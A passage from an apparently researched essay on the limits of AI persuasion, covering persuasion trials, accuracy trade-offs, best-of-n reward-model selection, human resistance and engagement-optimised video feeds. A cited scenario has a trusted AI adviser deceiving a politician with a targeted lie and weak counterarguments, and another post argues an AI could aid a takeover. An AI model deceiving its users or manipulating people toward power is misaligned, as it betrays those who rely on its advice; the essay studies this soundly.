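Personalisation made the models surprisingly little more persuasive. The researchers tried writing a participant's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, training models on personal data, and training a reward model to use such data. No method added as much as one point in any experiment. This counts against Kokotajlo's 2020 argument that AI would gain its advantage by refining strategies for particular kinds of people. It is not a full test of that argument, because the models knew only a participant's starting opinion, the reasons for it and at most nine facts such as age and party, while a social media company has years of data on what a user watches.

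Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most effective choices would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average set-up they tested. Among people who initially disagreed, the estimate was 26.5 points, compared with 15.2. Both increases are about 70%, which is a lot for a political campaign but far short of being able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything.

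### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

The most effective changes all made the model state more facts, or at least more things that sounded like facts. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the most persuasive set-ups, the model made about 22 such claims per conversation, compared with an average of fewer than six. At 0.3 points each, the extra claims would account for about five points of the 6.5-point gap in persuasion between these set-ups and the average. The later experiments against champion debaters pointed to the same explanation.

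Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Another AI model, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' data as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to lead with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, about twice the average. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o so much more persuasive also cut its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points.

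Larger models were not reliably more accurate either. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which was released over two years earlier.

The evidence suggests that the models didn't persuade people by lying. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims and became, if anything, slightly less persuasive. False claims didn't appear to persuade better than true ones once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A likelier explanation for the false claims is that a model asked for twenty facts about pension policy runs out of accurate ones and starts adding false ones.

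The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness depends on the subject. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, restricting the AI to accurate arguments removed about two thirds of its power to promote conspiracy theories. Plenty of true facts support each side of a dispute about pensions, but few support the existence of chemtrails. A more able model could find more true facts on an ordinary political question, so the trade-off there might shrink as models improve, but it couldn't find evidence for a false claim where none exists.

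### Newer models

The models in the 2025 study are now old, and no published trial seems to have used models released in 2026 to repeat its scaling test on people. The commercial models that beat champion debaters moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 11.8 points for the best ordinary model in the 2025 study, but the two trials used different questions and somewhat different conversations.

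*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) comes closest to comparing generations of models. It reports two experiments, run with 19,145 people in August and November 2025, on raising the minimum wage and on cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for cheaper tuition by 20 percentage points, while a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5. The chatbots had an advantage in this comparison because the video lasted at most a minute, while a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words and answered questions.

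Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their results are less clear. Grok 4 scored roughly twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a difficult test of expert knowledge, yet it was generally the least persuasive model in both experiments.

Grok 4 appeared in both, so it can serve as a rough baseline for the others. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 was 3.2 points ahead of Grok 4 in August, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 6.0 points ahead in November. GPT-4.1 was one point behind Grok 4 in August, and GPT-5 was 3.8 points ahead in November. This pattern is consistent with gradual improvement but doesn't establish it. Chance could explain part of the change, and in November the chatbots always argued against the participant's own view, whereas in August they argued the same side to everyone.

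The experiments also cast doubt on one of the levers, telling a model to lead with information. This instruction raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17 points to 20 but cut that of GPT-5 from 20 to 11. Across conversations, using sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion, while suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had a strong one. That may be partly because a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative to someone who already seems convinced. Still, an instruction that works on one generation of models may fail on the next, so a forecast based on the lever table above could be wrong.

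Some evidence suggests a broader link between models' ability and their persuasiveness. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment on nine controversial topics, in which more capable models were better at changing people's opinions. The weaker models often left people more attached to their original view. That would fit the idea that lack of ability limits persuasion among weaker models.

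### Why models get little practice at persuasion

AI models have improved fastest at tasks that a computer can check. When a model learns to program, it writes some code, a computer runs tests on it, and training makes the model more likely to write code like the code that passed. This can be repeated millions of times without human supervision. Persuasion has no equivalent test, because a program can't directly observe whether a person has changed their mind.

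Models therefore get almost no direct practice at persuasion. They are trained on a great deal of text about people and on ratings of their answers, which teaches them what people tend to write and prefer, but not what happens when they try one approach on a hesitant voter and then another. On this view, even very advanced models could remain mediocre persuaders.

The obvious remedy is to pay people to talk to the model, and any large AI company could afford to do so. Participants in the debater experiments earned about £12 an hour for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, or about £2.80 each, so a million conversations would cost about £2.8 million. The harder problem is that one conversation provides very little information. People change their answers for many reasons, and when someone's answer moves five points after a long exchange, it is difficult to tell which reply caused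 the change.

A reward model, a second model trained to predict persuasion, partly solves this. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved. It estimated how persuasive a possible next reply would be, given the conversation so far. The persuading model drafted at least twelve replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest estimate. The researchers had to collect the human feedback only once, and the reward model could then score new replies at almost no cost.

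This raised Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A company could restrict its most powerful models, but that wouldn't stop someone else from doing this with a free one. The gain for companies' finished models was much smaller, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter. The method only selected among the persuading model's drafts and left the model unchanged. The researchers think it would have worked better with more varied drafts.

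In the 2025 study, copying good examples barely helped, but learning from outcomes did help. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found the reverse pattern with other training methods. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, they gave 835 Americans texts from versions of the same small Llama model. Training it on examples of persuasive arguments made its texts more persuasive, by an amount psychologists would call small. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added nothing.

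The results may conflict because the studies were set up differently. Dalmiere and colleagues used single texts rather than conversations, and they first trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing. Their participants also responded no more to GPT-4 than to a neutral text, which is odd given other research in this field and suggests that the experiment was poor at detecting ordinary persuasion. Neither study shows that post-training reliably makes an already good model much more persuasive.

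#### Simulated listeners

A cheaper option is to have the model practise on other AI models that play the listener. The model could then hold millions of conversations overnight, but it might learn arguments that persuade AI models and not people.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared nine automated tests of persuasion by running each on the same fifteen models. In one test, the model plays a con artist who tries to get a donation from another AI. In another, it has to get another AI to say a codeword without realising it. A third scores how well the model rewrites a text to be more persuasive. If the tests measured a single skill, they should rank the models in roughly the same order.

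The models' rankings varied from test to test. The average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the newest, came first on two tests and last on another.

Refusals explain some of the disagreement, because a model that declines to play a con artist scores zero however persuasive it is. Excluding refusals only partly reduced the disagreement. The tests of honest argument mostly ranked models by general ability and agreed moderately with one another, while most tests of manipulation did neither. A company that trained a model on one of these tests would probably improve its score on that test, but no one would know whether the model had also become better at persuading people until someone tried it on people. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that the tests of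 belief change have a mixed record when compared with human results.

#### Data from ordinary users

Companies also have records that no researcher could afford to buy. Chatbot users argue with their chatbots about politics and other topics, and some eventually write that they are convinced. A company could search for those conversations and compare how often they occur with different models. Few users announce a change of mind, but with hundreds of millions of users there could still be many cases to count. The users who do announce one may just be polite or easily convinced.

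Social media provides a larger and cruder signal. Dalmiere and colleagues describe an earlier project that searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs by the same author, posted close together and saying nearly the same thing, where one received far more likes than the other. It found 1.57 million such pairs. A small model trained on explanations of why the more popular tweets did better reportedly became better than GPT-4 at making a text more persuasive. But people like tweets they enjoy or already agree with, so the project may have taught the model more about engagement than persuasion.

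Feeds get feedback automatically, so the shortage of practice is mainly a reason to expect slow progress in changing beliefs. But it can't be a hard limit on that progress, because ordinary commercial models already beat champion debaters in text with far less practice than they get at programming.

### Choosing among a million arguments

There is also a mathematical reason to think perfect persuasion is out of reach. Suppose a campaigner has 20 true facts about a proposed railway and wants a particular resident to support it. Each fact can be included in a leaflet or left out, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible selections. With 30 facts, there are more than a billion.

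Choosing which facts to include is hard because facts can change each other's meaning. "The line will carry 40,000 passengers a day" helps on its own, but next to "the line passes your street" it may suggest noise. If every fact worked independently, the campaigner could include each one that helps and leave out each one that hurts. When facts interact, the campaigner has to judge whole selections, and the number of possible selections doubles with every new fact.

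Zachary Wojtowicz, a behavioural economist, proved in 2024 that persuading people by choosing what information to show them is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that nobody knows a method that always finds a successful selection without the work growing explosively in difficult cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A persuasive selection is easy to follow once someone has found it. This may explain why lawyers and campaign strategists are expensive, and why facts that were publicly available all along can still persuade people.

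More computing power helps only slowly with this kind of problem. A persuader who checks every possible selection of facts needs about a thousand times more computing power to handle ten more facts. As with model size, multiplying computing power by a given factor produces only a fixed gain.

The result is much less reassuring in practice, because it concerns guaranteeing the best selection in the hardest cases, whereas a campaigner needs only a better selection than the opponent's. Delivery companies face a similarly hard problem when planning routes, and they find good ones every morning without finding the best. The proof also applies to human persuaders, so it gives no reason to think that AI will stop at the human level. If the computer scientists are right, it does rule out a general shortcut that finds the winning set of facts for every listener. Even an AI with enormous computing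 power would need to know how the resident would react to each selection, and it can't try a million leaflets on one person.

### Replacing talent with testing

Miro's story agrees that bottlenecks limit how addictive content is today, but suggests that testing on users makes artistic taste less important.

The reward model experiment offers some support for this. A small model that drafted twelve replies and sent the best one performed about as well as a far larger model that sent its first. Testing made up for the small model's lack of ability, even though the feedback on persuasion is much worse than the feedback a feed gets.

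Selection has diminishing returns too, though. If the quality of generated videos follows a bell curve, the best of twelve will be about 1.6 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above average, the best of a thousand about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. Going from a thousand videos to a million costs a thousand times as much but increases the winner's lead over the average by only about half. Two things could weaken this limit. Online popularity is usually far more lopsided than a bell curve, so a rare hit may be enormously better than the average. The system in the story also keeps each successful change and builds on it, so the average improves as well.

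The author posted the thesis before writing the story, and one objection was that content this compelling would need artificial general intelligence, by which point society would have bigger things to worry about. The author replies that nothing in the story needs it. That seems right for the feed, which only has to predict what will keep someone watching and gets clear feedback on every prediction. It is less convincing for the later chat personas, which have to hold a conversation that Miro wants to return to.

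A more hopeful objection was that AI could use the same powers to draw people into better lives. The author accepts this is possible but finds it easier to imagine bots selling pornography subscriptions, given what market incentives have already done to social networks. The disagreement is about incentives more than what models can do. A system able to keep Miro on NetMe could probably also get him to call his friends, but NetMe earns money only from keeping him there.

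## How far can people be moved at all?

Progress in AI persuasion could also stop because there is a limit to how far people can be persuaded. If no message could ever bring someone to betray a friend, a better model won't produce one. Such a limit probably exists for the most extreme forms of persuasion. It is less clear that the limit is low enough to prevent the internet from suddenly becoming hard to resist, and most of the arguments for a limit concern what people believe, not how long they keep scrolling.

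### From car salesman to mind control

In 2026 an online writer proposed a scale to make this disagreement more precise. The author wrote it in a day and invited readers to argue about where the ceiling lies.

| Level | What the AI could do |
|---|---|
| 1. Below human | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a reasonably good salesman |
| 2. Ordinary human | Match the best car salesman at a local dealership |
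| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history, and get someone to devote their life to a new cause |
| 4a. Charismatic leader for everyone | Do this to a great many people at once, choosing whatever works best on each |
| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Make people do some things they would never normally do, by means nobody understands |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Make people do anything their bodies can do, for example by playing a noise |

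The author thinks AI has already reached level 1 and would be surprised if anything above 4a were possible. Level 5 would require a sound or a text that puts a brain into one exact state. Researchers can do something similar to AI models with innocent-looking inputs that produce a chosen output, but they usually rely on knowing the numbers inside the model, and nobody has those numbers for a brain. Scientists have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they had to put proteins into the brain and shine light directly on it.

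Even level 3 may depend more on circumstances than on skill. Rasputin had great influence over the Russian royal family, but they believed he could heal their sick son. Other people saw what was happening and murdered him. Steve Jobs's charm sold computers and phones but did little else. An AI that copied either man's manner might not get his results. Another writer compares persuasion with noughts and crosses, a game so simple that a genius can't play it much better than a bright child. Persuasion is harder, but it is noisy and depends on luck, so extra skill may stop helping sooner than it does in chess.

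The AI models that beat champion debaters probably match level 2, but only roughly. They outperformed skilled people in short text chats, but shifting someone's view of pensions by 13 points is much less than winning their lifelong devotion.

The prediction that many people won't be able to help being swayed in their beliefs requires something like level 4a. The prediction about attention requires much less. *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, an account of a month-long persuasion contest, notes that getting someone to scroll for a few more seconds is far easier than getting them to give up a secret, which is easier than getting them to betray their family. Miro's feed attempts only the first of these, thousands of times, and no single attempt would require the skill of a good car salesman.

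### Forty-nine election experiments

Election campaigns provide the best evidence that people are hard to move, because campaigns spend so much money trying to move them. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns' efforts to persuade voters through contact such as mail, phone calls and visits. They also ran nine new experiments in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an organisation that canvasses door to door, which increased the evidence on personal contact about tenfold.

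In both sets of experiments, the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess for television and online advertising was also zero, although they had less evidence on those.

The contact itself seems to have had no effect on average. The experiments compared voters whom a campaign had contacted with similar voters whom it had left alone. The rival campaign could have cancelled out a real effect only by knowing which voters had been contacted and responding only to them.

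Campaign contact many months before an election often changed people's minds, but the change wore off before the vote. The same methods used close to the election usually had no effect, even immediately after the contact. Kalla and Broockman think this is because by election day voters have already heard the arguments they care to remember, and party loyalty mostly decides the rest.

The exceptions matter for AI. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow. They could also succeed in general elections when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side worked hard to find voters who would care. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state, Working America used early experiments to identify persuadable voters and gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than with ordinary targeting.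 The same researchers had found large and lasting effects from doorstep conversations about LGBTQ rights, according to HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes*.

The zero result therefore reflects the conditions of general elections more than human nature. People are hard to move once they have a party and have heard both sides. An AI could try to persuade them about something with no party label, such as whether a colleague is lying, and they may hear only one side. AI could also make finding persuadable voters cheap enough for any campaign, when today only large and sophisticated campaigns can do it.

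The AI chats before the 2024 election did shift opinions of the candidates, but most of that effect had faded about a month later. Kalla and Broockman were looking for changes that lasted until people voted.

### Why people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, in *Not Born Yesterday*, argues that people are much less gullible than critics of propaganda assume. He gives an evolutionary reason in strategy+business' *The evolution of trust*. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listeners did better by ignoring everyone, and communication would collapse. It hasn't, so people must have some way of filtering out bad information.

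Mercier calls this filter open vigilance. People check whether a claim fits what they already believe, whether the speaker has earned their trust and knows the subject, and whether the argument is good. If a claim fails these checks, they reject it by default. On this account, an unknown bot making a surprising claim will usually fail to persuade people, however well it writes.

The filter isn't perfect. A stranger who said he was a doctor without his wallet once talked Mercier out of twenty euros. Mercier explains that a real doctor would have repaid him, and that it is awkward to call a respectable-looking man a fraud to his face. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people aren't gullible, but argues from the same story that con artists can exploit good manners as well as gullibility, so deception may be common even among careful people. The review adds that people readily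 accept claims that fit what they already think, which deceivers can also exploit.

Evolution may also have made people good at persuading. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post about AI systems seeking power, suggested that persuading others has long helped humans have children, whereas mathematics mostly hasn't. If so, humans should be closer to the limit in persuasion, and AI should surpass them in mathematics long before it surpasses them in persuasion. The reader already had doubts, because AI seemed good at some kinds of argument. Those doubts look stronger since the trial against champion debaters and canvassers, whose results Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, called definitive for persuasion by text. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes some of the models in that trial.)

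Mercier's theory is less reassuring about AI than it first appears. He thinks changing someone's mind takes trust built over time, proven expertise and sound arguments. A stranger would struggle to gain these, but an AI assistant could gain all three by being useful for a year.

### An adviser that is usually right

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* bases its case on trust earned through good advice, rather than the pushy salesmanship that people who worry about AI persuasion tend to imagine. In its scenario, a politician has good reason to believe an AI. The politician once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, then learned to listen after the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

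When the AI later accuses the politician's longtime advisor of disloyalty, the politician sensibly asks it for evidence on the other side, and it gives the weakest counterarguments available. Most of the usual reasons for believing something then support the lie. The source has been right before, colleagues agree, the claim keeps coming up, and acting on it seems useful. Only a determined effort to check would help, but the politician is busy and has no particular reason to doubt this claim more than the AI's true ones.

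The AI doesn't need any tricks, and it tells only a modest lie. The post's author expects such a system to persuade most people to do something slightly crazy, but doesn't expect it to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. Much of this would fall below level 4 on the scale.

One reader objected that politicians already get biased advice from technical experts, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field, and that democracies have survived it. The author replied that a human adviser reaches only a few decision makers and leaves most of the thinking to them, while an AI might summarise every document a politician reads and advise the politician's colleagues too. The reader accepted that people would be tempted to rely on such capable systems, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for the problem. The disagreement is partly about words, since the AI would still change beliefs by communicating.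 But it would be able to do so because it gives good advice, an ability that persuasion trials don't measure.

A second AI could expose the first one's lies, but only if it could see them and had some reason to report them. The politician would then have to decide which AI to believe, and might pick a favourite or dismiss the whole thing as the sort of mistake AI systems make. Distrusting every AI would be safer, but the politician could then lose to rivals who trust theirs.

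The argument is plausible but untested, and it depends on a system that is better than people at every job that can be done remotely. Today's assistants are useful enough that people trust them somewhat, but they still make mistakes that remind people to check their work.

### Ten words and two million

The economist Bryan Caplan has said that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "words don't work that way."

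The scale's author mostly agrees, and compares the problem to chess. A superhuman chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces. Similarly, an AI that can send someone only 500 words may have too little to work with, however intelligent it is. It also learns little about its listener through a text box. Likewise, the picture on a computer's screen doesn't reveal what software the computer is running, and an attack that works on one piece of software will generally fail on another.

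This is a good argument against the idea that magic words could persuade someone, but a much weaker one against the idea that a long relationship could. If an AI companion sends someone 5,000 words a day, that adds up to more than 1.8 million words a year, and the companion can learn from every reply. AI systems can also produce voices, pictures and video. One commenter thinks falling in love is a better comparison than an argument, because people can fall for someone they know is bad for them, and falling in love usually takes more than one conversation. The people who have reportedly come to harm through chatbots generally talked to them at length.

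Caplan's example also combines a tiny message with an extreme act. Over months, an AI could ask for one small thing at a time, each only slightly stranger than the last. No trial has lasted long enough to show how far people would go.

### Knowing that it is a machine

People may also discount what an AI tells them because they know it is an AI. The scale's author recalls the story that early cinema audiences ducked when a train came towards the camera. Films are far more realistic now, but nobody runs for the exit, because people know they are in a cinema. The author also says their mother can get them to send her flowers on Mother's Day, but Claude can't.

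This rests on a more general claim that copying what something does is easier than making a copy nobody can tell apart from the original. An electric car does everything a petrol car needs to do, but anyone can hear the difference. An AI could do most of what a friend does and still be recognisably a machine.

If this discount were large, labelling AI content would be an effective defence. The evidence is mixed. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by nearly ten points on average. Almost everyone believed the labels, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people moved.

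AI labels mattered more for news headlines than for policy arguments. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2024 that people rated headlines as less accurate when a label said AI had written them, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. The drop was about a third as large as the drop from labelling a headline false. Labels may matter more for headlines because a reader can judge a policy argument without knowing who wrote it, but has to trust somebody that a news event happened.

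The voters in America, Canada and Poland who talked to chatbots before their elections also knew they were talking to AI, and the conversations still moved them. Labelling AI is worthwhile because people deserve to know who is addressing them, but a label does little to protect them from an argument they find convincing, and it doesn't show what the AI left out.

A person can still close the laptop to avoid being persuaded. That works well against a stranger's chatbot, but it gets harder as the person comes to depend on the AI. A politician would lose a valuable adviser, and a lonely person might lose their main source of company.

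### Slight advantages

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the upper limit on persuasion hardly matters, because an AI only slightly more persuasive than people should be able to help someone take over a country. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon did so with merely human abilities. The post answers a friend's objection that a computer can be hacked suddenly, but people in a society notice strange events and adapt to them.

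An obvious objection is that those men were lucky, and most people with their ambitions fail. The post suggests that an AI could back many people at once, then put more effort into whoever made progress. Or it might need only a few well-placed allies, such as the heads of AI companies, whose products reach hundreds of millions of people.

This is a serious argument about power, but the threshold concerns a large share of the public. An AI could win over three chief executives while almost everyone else could still resist it. A slight advantage used on the whole public could decide a close vote, but that would also differ from the predicted danger, because no voter would have lost the ability to resist.

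### Bribes and threats

Persuasion looks less limited if it includes bribery, blackmail and lies. For a year and a half, one sceptic thought superpersuasion was absurd because they imagined ordinary talk that somehow made everyone agree. They changed their mind after a friend listed these other methods.

The month-long contest gives an idea of what those methods can do. Its organiser writes a newsletter for Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions. The organiser opened a bet on whether anyone could persuade them to settle it as "yes", promised to try hard to settle it as "no", and would have put the chance of a "no" at about 80%. A couple of hundred people placed bets, and many tried to influence the result. They offered cat pictures and threatened bad ratings, and one threatened to cut off his own toes.

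They won. Users pledged about $4,000 in donations, though the organiser guessed that half of it might have gone to charity anyway. Much of the credit went to a man called Tony, who had been posting long daily messages that looked partly AI-written. Then he met the organiser in person, turned out to be pleasant, and explained that he had a bet with his son. The bet became one of the most persuasive parts of the campaign.

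One reader concluded that bribery and blackmail work best. The organiser thought bribery had limits and worked far better when combined with other methods, and doubted that a bribe from an AI would count as superhuman, since people can offer bribes too. A critic replied that very little can be learned from an experiment whose result costs $4,000. The experiment involved one person, who had agreed to be persuadable and could choose when to give in.

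Cost also limits what bribery could do to a whole population. Bribing a million people at $4,000 each would cost $4 billion. Lies and threats are much cheaper to send, so including them raises the limit on how far people can be moved more than including bribery does. But victims can warn others and go to the police.

### How people and rivals push back

The organiser thought the main lesson was that persuasion is thermostatic, meaning that pressure in one direction creates pressure in the other. When one side offered a donation or threatened bad ratings, the other could do the same. A large AI campaign for one political party would probably provoke an equally large one against it.

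A reader pointed out that some persuasion grows stronger as more people join in. Peer pressure can start with one person offering someone a beer and end with the whole group chanting at them to drink. Rivals limit persuasion only where someone has a reason to oppose it and can reach the same people.

People can also learn to resist persuasion. An older essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that famous people already live in something like a world full of propaganda bots. Strangers constantly feign friendship with them to win their support, and they mostly ignore it. Ordinary users could avoid bots by sticking to small communities whose members know each other. Websites could charge for accounts or ask users to prove they are human. Companies might avoid using bots for fear of being caught, since someone who discovered that a friend of a year was a bot promoting Pepsi might never buy Pepsi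 again.

The essay also claims that arguments are already plentiful. Alex Berenson, an American writer, produces more arguments against COVID vaccines than most people will ever read. A million bots doing the same would change little, because what people see depends on the media and their own habits. Bots would also compete with each other to be among the few online friends and influencers a person has time for. This is reassuring unless one company runs both the bots and the feed, because it could then give its own bots more space.

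Some evidence suggests that familiarity weakens AI persuasion. A large experiment compared two AI models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, with people who had an incentive to persuade. The models' advantage shrank over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders remained as persuasive as before. Participants may have learned to recognise how the models argued, though the models might also have been repeating themselves. Both models are now old, and a company could train a newer one to vary its approach.

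Many readers now recognise signs of AI writing too, such as long messages that say very little. But they miss AI writing that lacks those signs. Members of r/ChangeMyView argued with AI accounts for months without realising it.

All these defences take time, and some have drawbacks. The essay's author, for example, expects to block more strangers who would have become real friends. The defences could work quite well against gradual change but come too late for an abrupt one.

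### Limits that don't protect anyone from a feed

Most of these limits concern belief and do little to stop compulsive use. Open vigilance is a way of checking claims, but a clip of a racing-game shortcut contains no claim worth checking. Party loyalty makes a voter's choice of candidate harder to change, but it doesn't affect how many videos the voter watches. The narrow channel also matters less, because people spend hours a day on a feed and it only has to keep them there a little longer.

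Knowing that AI is involved doesn't help Miro either. He disapproves of AI throughout the story but keeps watching. A label would help people who dislike AI-generated videos avoid them, but it wouldn't give someone who already knows and still finds the video funny a reason to stop.

Rivalry may even make matters worse when the rivals want people to do the same thing. Two political campaigns want opposite votes, so their efforts can offset each other. But YouTube and TikTok both earn money when someone stays up watching videos, and each has to improve its feed to keep up with the other. Few companies make money from getting people to put their phones down, and those that do, such as makers of blocking software, are tiny by comparison.

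Some adaptation carries over, since people can get bored of a style of video or install a blocker. Closing the app also works for anyone able to do it. But the prediction is that many people will want to close it and fail, so the fact that they are free to close it doesn't show the prediction is wrong.

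## Can feeds and generated media hold people who want to leave?

Feeds keep many people scrolling for longer than they want, but they rarely hold anyone as completely as NetMe holds Miro. In the best experiment on the subject, people given a tool for limiting their own use cut it by about a sixth, and people paid to cut down did so by more than a third. Most people can leave, at least for a while and with some help. There is less evidence that generated video can hold anyone, and the most prominent app for it lost about half its users within months.

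### Why attention is easier to improve than belief

In an online debate about AI propaganda, a sceptic argued that most media would keep optimising for engagement as AI advanced, because engagement pays for itself. A video that keeps people watching sells more advertisements and produces more data, which both help the company improve the next video. Persuasive content usually needs a sponsor, and it has to compete with engaging content for space.

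A rough calculation shows how many fewer people a study needs to measure engagement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d* between two versions of something, a researcher needs about 16*s*²/*d*² people in each group, where *s* is the outcome's standard deviation.

If opinions have a spread of 30 points, a company would need 14,400 people in each group to detect a difference of one point. At about £2.80 per conversation, as in the debater experiments, the test would cost about £80,000.

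Suppose daily watch time has a spread of 60 minutes and the company wants to detect a gain of 0.6 minutes. The company would need 160,000 people in each group, far more than for the opinion test, but its servers already record how long each person watches. Meta estimated that 3.56 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in March 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. A company with that many users could run about 11,000 of these tests at once without putting anyone in more than one.

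The opposing forecaster called these good points but doubted that companies would always focus only on engagement. Platforms already spend money on removing posts, which a company that cared only about engagement would presumably not do. They could also survey users about their opinions and tune the feed to the answers, although the forecaster knew of none that did, and someone would have to pay for it.

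A feed can also change how long people stay without changing what they think. Before the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent considerably less time on the platforms than users who kept the normal feed, roughly a fifth less on Facebook. The researchers found no significant change in their political attitudes.

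### The optimisation loop

Michel and Gandon (2024), in *Pay Attention*, describe a self-reinforcing loop in which a platform recommends something, records how the user reacts and uses the reaction to choose the next recommendation. If AI also makes the content, the loop could work like this:

1. A generator makes several variants of a video, perhaps with different voices, colours or opening seconds.
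2. The platform shows each variant to a random group of users.
3. It measures how long each group watches.
4. It keeps the variant that people watched longest, and the generator makes new variants of that one.
5. The platform repeats the process separately for each kind of user, such as American girls aged 16 to 18, or even for each person.

A feed algorithm can select the video that works best without anyone understanding why it works. Michel and Gandon point out that the algorithm finds features of content that happen to exploit a psychological weakness, rather than discovering the weakness itself. People may never be able to say what those features are.

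Much of this loop is standard practice with ordinary videos. Meta's finance chief said in April 2026 that the company had doubled the length of the user histories it uses to train Instagram's recommendations and shortened the time before its systems could recommend a new post. According to MarketBeat, posts from the same day now make up over 30% of recommended Reels (Meta's short videos), more than double the share a year earlier. YouTube offers creators a small version of the whole loop. They can upload up to three thumbnails for a video, and YouTube tests them on viewers and picks the one that produces the most watch time.

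Generated content has gone furthest in advertising. Meta's *2026* (2026), a company post about its AI work, puts the annual revenue rate of the company's video generation tools at $10 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Businesses use the tools to make advertisements, and Meta's systems predict which ones each person will respond to. Meta also uses AI to dub existing videos into other languages, and reports that this has increased the time people spend on Instagram, probably because people watch more videos when they can understand them.

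The fourth step is the first conjectural one. No company appears to have publicly described a feed that automatically adjusts a video generator based on watch time.

| Step | Videos made by people | AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| Make variants | Creators do this slowly | Users and advertisers do this by writing prompts |
| Choose what each person sees | Standard practice | Standard practice, including for advertisements |
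| Measure the response | Standard practice | Standard practice, including for advertisements |
| Use the response to make the next video | Creators copy what worked | People can change their prompts, but no company has described automating this in a feed |
| Make a separate version for each group | Usually too expensive | Possible, but undocumented in a feed |

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, expects feeds to include games and worlds that people create with a prompt, according to BestMediaInfo's *Zuckerberg says AI will change how you watch and shop in 2026*. This plan would add new kinds of content, but a person would still write the prompt. The missing step is to use watch time to guide what the generator makes, which doesn't look technically difficult. A company could do this without telling anyone, though it would have to pay to generate many videos that nobody wants to watch.

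### Sora and Vibes

OpenAI's Sora app was the clearest public test of whether people would keep returning to a feed of generated video. OpenAI released it on iPhones in September 2025 and on Android phones in November. Users could scan their faces and put themselves or consenting friends into realistic videos.

Downloads of OpenAI's Sora app peaked at about 3.3 million in November and fell to about 1.1 million by February, according to data from the research firm Appfigures in iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. Downloads count new arrivals, so they would eventually fall even if everybody stayed. The number of users is a better sign of interest. It reached about a million and then dropped to around 500,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*.

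OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close its video app, Sora. A spokesperson cited growing demand for computing power and said the Sora team would continue research to advance robotics, according to Distractify's *OpenAI Is Shutting Down Its Video Generation App Sora*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding and business products because of competition from Anthropic, and that OpenAI staff worried that low-quality videos made for engagement would damage the company's reputation. The app also had copyright problems.

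*Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports Altman's later account of getting "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora and once scrolling for three hours on a Saturday. The headline presents this as the reason OpenAI closed Sora, but the article's summary attributes the closure to computing costs, which fits the other reports. Altman's experience is better evidence of TikTok's pull than of Sora's, and he did manage to delete the app.

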